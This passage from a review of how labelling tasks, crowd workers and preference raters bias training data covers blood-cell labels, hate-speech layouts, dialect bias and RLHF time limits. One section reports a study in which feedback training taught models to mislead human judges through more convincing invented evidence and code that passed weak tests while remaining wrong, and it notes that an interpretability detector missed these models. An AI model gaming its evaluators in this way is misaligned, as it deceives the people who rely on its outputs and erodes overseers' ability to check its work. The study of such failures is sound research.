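Even a perfect correction could have increased misses, though. It would make a worker's probabilities match how often the cells really are blasts, and because blasts are rare, a worker with only a weak impression of one should usually put it below 50%. By the rates in the table, the individual correction reduced wrong labels from 15–20% of images to about 14%, because it removed more false alarms than it added missed blasts.

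Averaging the workers' answers then preserved this caution, when combining them should have reduced it. With 20% blasts, the odds that a cell is a blast are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at it. If one worker's impression doubles the odds, they become 2 to 4, and the worker should say 33%. If three workers independently form impressions of the same strength, the odds double three times, to 8 to 4, so their combined answer should be 67%, but the average of their three answers is 33%.

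This explains why a second correction, fitted to the crowd's averages, worked so well. It cut misses from about 55% to about 9% and left false alarms at about 3%. Misses also now fell steeply as the average included more workers' answers, whereas without the correction they had stayed near 55% regardless of the crowd's size.

The crowd correction doesn't change how the crowd ranks the images, provided a is positive. With a and b both 3, it turns every average above 27% into a probability above 50%, so a developer who needed only yes-or-no labels could get the same ones by lowering the cut-off for the original averages to 27%. The workers' combined answers already separated most blasts from normal cells, and the misses came mostly from setting the cut-off at 50%.

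Epping and colleagues tested the crowd correction only on probabilities they had already corrected for each worker. They didn't try it on the raw probabilities or on the share of yes votes, so it is unclear whether correcting for each worker first is necessary. Any version also needs images with known answers, and for blood cells these answers are expert opinions. Three specialists labelled the 748 cell images that Lyu and colleagues used, and all three agreed on only 547.

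### Image models trained on the labels

The researchers then trained image models on eight sets of labels, four from each of the groups with 20% and 50% blasts in their feedback: yes-or-no answers, raw probabilities, individually corrected probabilities and fully corrected probabilities. They started from GoogLeNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They trained each model on about four fifths of the 750 images and tested it on the rest against the true labels. They kept all rotations of a cell on the same side of the split, so that no model was tested on a rotated copy of an image it was trained on.

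The crowd's bias passed into the models. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, models trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels. On a set with 150 blasts, that is 36 misses instead of 42. Models trained on raw probabilities missed fewer, and those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. Models also missed fewer blasts when the feedback was balanced, but they raised slightly more false alarms. All the models learned from the same cells and started from the same network, which is good evidence that the labels caused these differences.

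The small drop from 28% to 24% may have come from random labelling errors that averaged out across similar cells. Epping and colleagues infer that models may not inherit the bias in full. But they did not train a model on the true labels, so we don't know how many blasts the network would miss with correct labels. Some of the 24% may be the network's own mistakes, in which case it inherited less of the workers' error than the 24% would imply. The margins of error reflect only repeated draws from the same workers' answers and repeated splits of the same images, so a new crowd or a new set of cells could give a different gap.

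The models' probabilities were less reliable than the labels they had learned from. Epping and colleagues sorted images into ten bands by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each band with the true share of blasts. If the predictions in a band average 30% but half the images are blasts, the band's error is 20 percentage points. The calibration error is the average across bands, weighted by the number of images in each. It was higher for the models than for their training labels in all eight cases. Among the labels from the 20% group, the fully corrected ones still produced much better-calibrated models than the others. A model can therefore miss fewer cancers than its training labels did but give a doctor less reliable probabilities.

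*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a companion paper by the same team, also found that corrected probabilities from DiagnosUs workers made models more accurate. It found a trade-off between giving well-calibrated probabilities and matching people's uncertainty about each image.

### Rarer targets and other tasks

These results all come from one yes-or-no task in which a fifth of the images were positive. Caruso and colleagues note that targets often make up less than 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport security. They found that people's criterion shifted further as targets became rarer. If workers know how rare the targets are, labels from such settings could therefore contain more misses than those on DiagnosUs.

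Without feedback, people can make the opposite error and over-report the rare category. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by David Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple and weren't told if they were right. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a similar pattern when 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". An algorithm had passed these pictures to humans because it could not classify them confidently. People whose set consisted mostly of one type, whether smooth or non-smooth, made more mistakes on that type than people with a balanced set did. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, like students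 in a multiple-choice exam when the answer keeps coming out as C. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the blood cell results, where workers who had learned that blasts were rare reported too few of them. The galaxy participants apparently expected variety and reported too much of it. A developer who knows only that one class was rare can't tell whether people labeled too few or too many items as that class.

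## Crowd labels that change with the layout and effort of the task

Workers in the blood cell contest labelled the same cells differently depending on the feedback they had received. People who label text also give different answers depending on how a developer arranges the task, including whether two questions share a screen and how much typing an answer requires. Much of the evidence comes from social media posts labelled to train models that detect abuse.

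### Five layouts for the same tweets

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork platform Prolific and randomly assigned each of them one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the same definitions, which described hate speech as expressing hatred towards a group or aiming to insult or humiliate its members, and offensive language as highly offensive but falling short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and each tweet had three labellers per layout.

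| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

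The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the layout developers use most, because it needs the fewest clicks. The box for hate speech came first on that screen, so some people may have ticked it and moved on without considering the second box. That would explain why offensive labels fell by about seven points compared with the two-screen layouts, but not why hate speech labels fell too. Alternatively, people who see the two categories side by side may dwell on the difference between them and become stricter about both. A sixth layout with the boxes reversed would have helped separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included one.

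In the last two layouts, annotators used each label more often when it came in the first pass through the tweets than in the second. Tired or bored people may stop looking for reasons to tick a box. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), summarises a separate analysis of item order, in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive the more statements they had already judged. If a developer shows everyone the items in the same order, those at the end will therefore get slightly fewer such labels than they would have at the start.

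The size and direction of a layout effect are hard to predict, so a developer has to test more than one layout to find them. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which a single screen produced more offensive labels (40.0%) than two screens did (35.4% with hate speech first and 33.8% with offensive language first). In the later experiment, the single screen produced fewer. Asking about hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels by 7.3 percentage points in the earlier experiment but only 1.4 in the later one.

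### What the classifiers learned

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. They started with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, then trained it further on 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They repeated the training ten times for each layout and averaged the results.

They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of "yes" labels a model matches and the share of "no" labels it matches. On the combined test labels from all five layouts, models trained on the single-screen labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These gaps are small. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the other layouts, which suggests that ordinary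 disagreement between annotators obscured much of the difference between layouts.

Comparing the models' predictions shows more about the effect of layout than comparing their scores. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, the majority labels from the single screen agreed with those from the other four layouts at 0.63 to 0.66, while those four agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74. For the trained models, the corresponding figures were 0.68 to 0.75 and 0.86 to 0.90. The models agreed more than the labels did, but the gap between the single screen and the other layouts widened. Training appears to have averaged out much of the random disagreement and kept the part that came from the layout.

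Hate speech did not follow this pattern. Agreement rose from 0.48–0.60 for the labels to 0.75–0.84 for the models, and no layout clearly stood apart. The evidence that a layout effect passes into a model is therefore fairly good for the other label but weak for hate speech. On a different task, *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that the amount of context annotators saw changed both the emotions they attributed to speakers and the performance of classifiers that used those labels.

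### Tweets in African American English

Annotators also judge posts by their own language conventions. African American English has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for something that happens regularly, and some words that sound abusive to outsiders are friendly among its speakers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators of several widely used datasets rated posts with more markers of this dialect as more toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American.

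Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). Davidson had helped build one of the best-known collections of such tweets in 2017, and Kern and colleagues later drew their 3,000 tweets from it.

A difference in rates doesn't prove that annotators misread the dialect, because the two groups of tweets might also differ in content. Sap and colleagues addressed this by telling some annotators the likely dialect of a tweet or the likely race of its author. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The words were the same, so at least part of the original rating came from how annotators read them.

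It is harder to say which set of labels was better. People who learn that a tweet is in African American English may understand it correctly, or they may avoid calling it offensive for fear of looking racist. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such information can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. Comparing the labels with judgments by people who speak the dialect would be a better test than measuring how much the labels changed.

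*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and others, which found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ignorance of the dialect could explain the first result but hardly the second. Telling annotators about the dialect would probably do little to change labels that come from such beliefs.

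The problem persisted after the first datasets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested tools on posts from Twitter and YouTube and on two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were biased against expressions from African American English, even when the tests controlled for grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

Replacing the annotators with language models may not help. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title partly on 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard and one in African American English. Nineteen models gave 144,402 responses to questions about these texts. Because the content matched, it can't explain differences in the responses within a pair, as it might have in the early comparisons. But the pairs can't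 show where a model's bias came from, since language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text as well as from human labels.

### When one answer brings more work

Some survey questions lead to follow-ups only if the answer is "yes". If a person says they bought a coat in the past month, the interviewer asks what it cost, where they bought it and who it was for. After a few of these, people learn that a "yes" brings more questions, and some begin to say "no" to avoid them. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. They can detect it by asking some people all the opening questions before any of the follow-ups. Those people don't yet know that a "yes" brings more questions. If they say "yes" more often than people who get the follow-ups straight away, some of the second group's "no" answers were probably false.

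Labelling tasks often require more work for one label than for another. An annotator who calls a comment abusive may have to highlight the abusive words or justify the decision, while "not abusive" leads straight to the next item. The five layouts did not test the effect of this extra work, because neither label required any follow-up. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the now common setting where an AI system suggests a label and a person checks it.

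Their 2,784 participants, all from the United States, looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for one year and one category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

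The experiment varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues counted only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. As they had predicted, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, whether those were wrong or right. They judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% in the group that didn't have to type anything. That small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

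The extra typing must have put people off mistaken rejections in particular, so laziness alone does not explain the results. A person who accepted all seven suggestions would get three right. The group without the extra typing averaged 4.6, so on average each person rightly rejected about 1.6 more suggestions than they wrongly rejected. If the typing had made people drop the same share of their right and wrong rejections, they would have lost more right ones than wrong ones, and accuracy would have fallen. Perhaps they looked for the correct figure and found that the AI had already given it, or perhaps they gave up only the rejections they were unsure about.

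A developer may still prefer to avoid the extra step, because a wrong figure that someone approves enters the dataset as verified, while a correct figure that is rejected can go to a second person for checking. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, so that one group judges the suggestions and another supplies the corrections.

### Pay, attitudes to AI and knowledge

The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic payment. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong didn't matter either, although people generally spent longer on those tables than on the later ones.

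Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI and automation, and a week later 1,230 of them checked the tables. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. In the researchers' analysis, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

The sceptics' advantage partly reflects the design, however. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, their tendency to reject suggestions could cause more errors than it prevents. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that goes with scepticism may explain the advantage.

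Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the knowledge needed to spot it than on any of the experimental changes. They caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

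*Bias in the Loop* had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it couldn't measure how many errors the suggestions caused. It also didn't train a model on the results. Other work gives some reason for concern. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, reports that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible machine suggestion than to do the work that disagreeing requires. Beck and colleagues cite an older study in which mistakes in machine-suggested labels followed more regular patterns than mistakes people made unaided. If most annotators accept the same wrong suggestion, a majority vote won't correct it.

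### Workers who use chatbots without saying so

A developer who supplies AI suggestions knows that they influenced the labels, but may not know when an annotator pastes an item into a chatbot and submits its answer as their own. Annotators paid a fixed amount per task have a reason to do this, because finishing faster raises their hourly pay.

If three workers consult the same chatbot, the developer pays for three opinions and gets something close to one. The design of the task would also affect the chatbot's answers. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, lists habits that language models share with human respondents, such as a tendency to agree and a preference for the first option. A badly ordered list of labels could therefore bias the results even if no human read it.

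This kind of substitution is hard to detect in labels. An essay may contain phrases typical of a chatbot, but the single word "offensive" looks the same whoever chose it. Checking workers against items with known answers catches careless people, but a good chatbot would pass many of these checks. Eckman and colleagues point to a 2026 study, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, that compares the prevalence of AI agents and the quality of data across several online sample providers. The study covers online samples in general, so its rates may not hold for paid labelling, where tasks, payment and checks differ. Concern about labels is currently based more on workers' incentives than on a measured rate of substitution.

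### Differences of view

Many researchers object to treating varied labels as errors. Munir and colleagues argue that disagreement shows how different people experience the same text, and that developers lose this information when they reduce the labels to a majority vote. They add that workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants, which keeps their disagreement out of the labels.

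This objection is strong for some of the dialect results. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) had language models rate posts while playing people of different backgrounds. "Black" personas rated some posts as much less toxic than "conservative" personas did, and all of those posts used a racial slur in its reclaimed, friendly sense. The paper notes that human raters had split in the same way in the 2022 study of annotators' beliefs. Averaging those ratings would give a middling toxicity score that neither group chose, and a majority vote would adopt the larger group's view.

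Annotators also often contradict themselves, which stable differences of view would not explain. *Consistency is Key* (2023) asked 16 people to label the same 50 posts as offensive or not offensive twice, two weeks apart. On average, people changed their own answer on 25.6% of the posts, and two different people disagreed on 31.7%, so individual inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between people. The study was small and used posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both rates would probably be lower for an ordinary set.

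Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a way to separate views from mistakes. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write the label as

label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt).

Here μ_j is the reading of the item that annotators share, and δ_ij is the lasting difference between that reading and annotator i's own. Together they make up the label the annotator believes is right. The other terms are sources of error. β_j is the difficulty of the item, ρ_i is a stable habit of the annotator, such as missing sarcasm, and σ_ijt is a passing influence, such as tiredness. If one person calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another calls it harmless, and both stand by their answers later, the difference belongs in δ. If one of them reverses their answer after a night's sleep, the change belongs in σ.

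Chew and colleagues studied labels for 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and accepted about 90%. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others, and some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would suggest. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual points of view describe this dataset better than a single truth with errors around it.

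Their evidence for that is suggestive. The clearest sign of a real difference in outlook is the pattern of agreement between particular pairs of annotators. That pattern was the smallest of the three main sources of variation, after annotator strictness and item difficulty. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two people can also agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. With only four annotators, there were few pairs to compare.

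Differences of opinion can't explain the effect of the layouts. Kern and colleagues assigned people to layouts at random and found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups, so each group should have held much the same mix of opinions. Yet one group called 51.6% of the tweets offensive and another called 59.0% of the same tweets offensive. The same reasoning applies to telling annotators about a tweet's dialect and to making people type corrections. Each layout might still draw a legitimate answer to a slightly different question, but then the developer chose the question by choosing the layout, probably without realising it. This explanation doesn't apply to the emissions tables, because whether a figure is correct doesn't depend on what the person checking it thinks of AI.

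Studying disagreement more closely would not reveal the layout effect either. The framework has no term for the layout, and Chew and colleagues leave such effects to future work. If every annotator uses the same screen, it pushes all their answers in the same direction, and its effect looks like part of their shared reading of the item. A developer can detect the effect only by giving some annotators a different screen.

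## Preference raters judging chatbot answers under time limits

Preference raters have to read two chatbot answers, often under a time limit. Each answer may run to several paragraphs, whereas someone labeling a tweet reads only a sentence or two. Checking whether the answers are true can take longer than raters are paid for, but they can judge tone and length immediately.

### The job and its timers

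Companies that build chatbots hire most of their raters through contractors. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that one contractor, the Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic, employed about 1,400 raters in the United States to work on Google's AI products. Generalists started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more. Specialists can now earn far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters offered a civil rights attorney that rate.

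Much of this work now involves scoring answers against written criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about the data firm Mercor on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya. Mercor offered her a project on a Sunday evening, and the briefing was 45 minutes after she signed. She worked that night until she had to sleep, judging how well a chatbot had followed users' instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

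*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the most detailed figures on time pressure. For this report, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% of all respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

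The union recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey also included content moderators and people who rate search results. Its percentages therefore can't be applied to preference raters as a whole, but workers at several contractors described similar timers.

One worker at the contractor Telus might get five minutes to check a video up to three hours long, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, the top of the pay range another Telus worker gave, spending ten minutes on a five-minute task cuts the hourly rate to $7. A former worker on the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired if it went over its maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it.

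Contractors check raters by mixing in items with known answers, having other people review their work, or both. A GlobalLogic worker told the union that raters had to be 97% accurate, though their instructions didn't cover many of the answers they saw. When a comparison is a matter of judgment, "accurate" can only mean agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key, so a rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to guess what the reviewer would choose.

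Guidelines can also steer raters towards style by asking them to judge answers they don't fully understand. A rater who can't follow a proof can still see whether it is polite and neatly laid out. Google used to tell raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. In late 2024, according to the union report, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

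The contractors' own policies give a better impression. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public set of ratings, says that the vendor Scale AI sets pay by skill and local living costs and has specialists review pay disputes. The other vendor, Translated, lets annotators appeal bad reviews. These stated policies don't show how often appeals succeed.

Some accusations against GlobalLogic are unproven. Ricardo Levario, a super rater, helped circulate a survey about pay in January 2025. Two weeks later the company banned using its social channels during working hours, and it fired him that month. Fortune (2025) reported that the union had complained to the federal labor board, which had too few members to rule on the complaint at the time of Fraizer's article. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays another allegation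 that GlobalLogic replaced experienced raters with cheaper ones. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its employees' conditions.

### Why haste favours what is quick to see

Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct but hesitant, and another is wrong but confident. Raters choose the correct answer if they check the facts and the confident one if they go by tone. If raters have time to check 60% of such pairs, the correct answers win 60% of the votes, and the reward model scores them higher. If a tighter time limit cuts that to 40%, the wrong answers get the higher scores.

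Rushing would do less damage if raters guessed at random when they didn't check. If they checked 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest, the correct answer would still win 70% of the votes. The ranking flips only because all the raters who don't check rely on the same cue.

### Confident answers that hide mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much different faults lower a rating. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. Crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content lowered it much less.

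Factual errors were also among the hardest to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers agreed at 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only at 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false, so workers seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgments.

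In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than usual in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

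The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own checks are an imperfect standard. The experiment also did not vary how much time workers had, so it shows that tone affects judgments of fact but not how much a time limit adds to that effect.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward confidence, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also report that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is only weak evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive, because Llama 2 differed from the others in many other ways.

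### Length, speed and familiar wording

A long answer looks thorough and takes longer to check. If each factual claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 30 claims has a 60% chance. A rater with five minutes is less likely to find a given error in the longer answer.

Models can learn to exploit a preference for length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The model's answers became longer and worse. Ordinary visitors to the site cast those votes, so the preference doesn't depend on time limits for paid raters.

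Length is easy to measure, and Lambert notes that developers can detect and reduce a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers more easily than a liking for flattery, which the next section covers. He also describes "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much. Raters who run out of time before they finish reading would produce the same pattern.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked for such preferences in Skywork, a public dataset used to train all four reward models in the study. It counted how often a suspect feature appeared in the chosen and rejected answers across 2,500 comparisons. It also used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature to compare how strongly the feature influenced people's choices and the reward models' scores. The reward models relied on these features more than people did. So part of the bias arises in training,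 when a model exaggerates a weak pattern in the ratings, and better raters alone would not remove that part.

Ratings can also reflect things that aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, and warns that people may mark an answer down for arriving slowly, whatever its quality. A reward model is given only the text, so if the faster chatbot also uses more bullet points, the model could learn to reward bullet points when people were voting for speed.

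Annotators also have a less obvious preference for familiar wording, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue from psychological research that annotators favour text that resembles what they already know, and they report finding this bias in several preference datasets. They say it plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a trained chatbot keeps giving much the same answer to an open request, such as "tell me a joke".

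A mild preference of this kind can have a large effect. Under the usual formula for RLHF, an ideally trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(reward/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose raters' liking for familiar text adds α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability to its reward. Among answers of equal merit, the new probability is then proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/λ. If the original model chose between two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, and α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the power is 6. The first joke's share rises from 60% to about 92%. The values of α and λ are invented, but they show how a model can nearly stop telling a joke that raters liked almost as much.

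Preference ratings are probably not the only cause of reduced variety in answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the variety of answers from 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. Two lines of the model went through the same three training stages with different data, and the same method affected variety differently. This suggests that the worked examples a model sees before the ratings also matter, but it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because ratings are part of the data. The title of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) indicates that further training can also restore variety.

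### Models that became more convincing but not more accurate

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on feedback makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. Their models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people. The experiment is still useful because the researchers measured accuracy, human approval and human error separately, before and after training.

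In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right option. In the second task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues trained models with three different rewards. Two came from reward models for answers to questions. One of these had learned from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The third reward was for programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated human checking. People had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program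 that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computing students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions and 250 programming problems without knowing whether the model that produced them had been through the feedback training. Nobody saw the same problem twice. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

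The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. People's judgments changed a great deal.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
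| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

People can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, and the table allows a rough estimate of each. If accuracy stayed the same, the rise in errors equals the extra wrong acceptances plus the extra wrong rejections, and the rise in approval equals the extra wrong acceptances minus the extra wrong rejections. For programs the two rises are almost equal (14.4 and 14.3 points), so nearly all the extra errors were bad programs that people accepted. In the first row, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0, which implies about 10.8 more wrong acceptances and 4.8 more wrong rejections per 100 outputs. So training with that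 reward also made correct answers harder to recognise.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Judges used the full three minutes on questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. The model's programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed people's first test.

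When Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is the best evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The problem is harder to catch because wrong outputs can also fool a developer who spot-checks a few of them. A detection method that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models trained with imperfect rewards.

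The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of time limits. The limit applied only to the final judgments, and one of the rewards came from people who had no time limit. No comparison group judged the outputs without a limit, so nobody knows how many errors more time would have prevented. Approval rose most in programming, where the feedback training used no human ratings.

It is also unclear how much of the passage the model could see. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the options as input, but some of the arguments quote the passage. If the model saw only part of the passage, it had more room to improve its arguments than its answers. It must still have had some room to improve its answers, because training on the true answers raised accuracy.

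### Stress as a shared source of bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example after hours of prompts about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and put off any advice. A model trained on these choices would answer the same way.

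This hypothesis has no direct evidence yet, as its proponents acknowledge. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Some preference raters may also do that work, or see distressing prompts in their own. In the union survey, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support. But evidence that data workers are under strain doesn't show that strain changes their ratings. The direction of any effect is also unknown, since a tired rater might just as easily prefer the shorter answer.

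Under the proposed mechanism, strain makes raters more likely to choose the more comforting answer. If strain affects a fraction f of ratings and raises the chance of that choice by δ in those ratings, the overall chance rises by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of ratings are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward model then scores the comforting answer higher by ln(53/47), or about 0.12. In an ideally trained model, this multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 1.1 if λ is 1 and 3.3 if λ is 0.1. The same shift in the ratings could therefore have a trivial or conspicuous effect, depending on the λ the developer uses in training.

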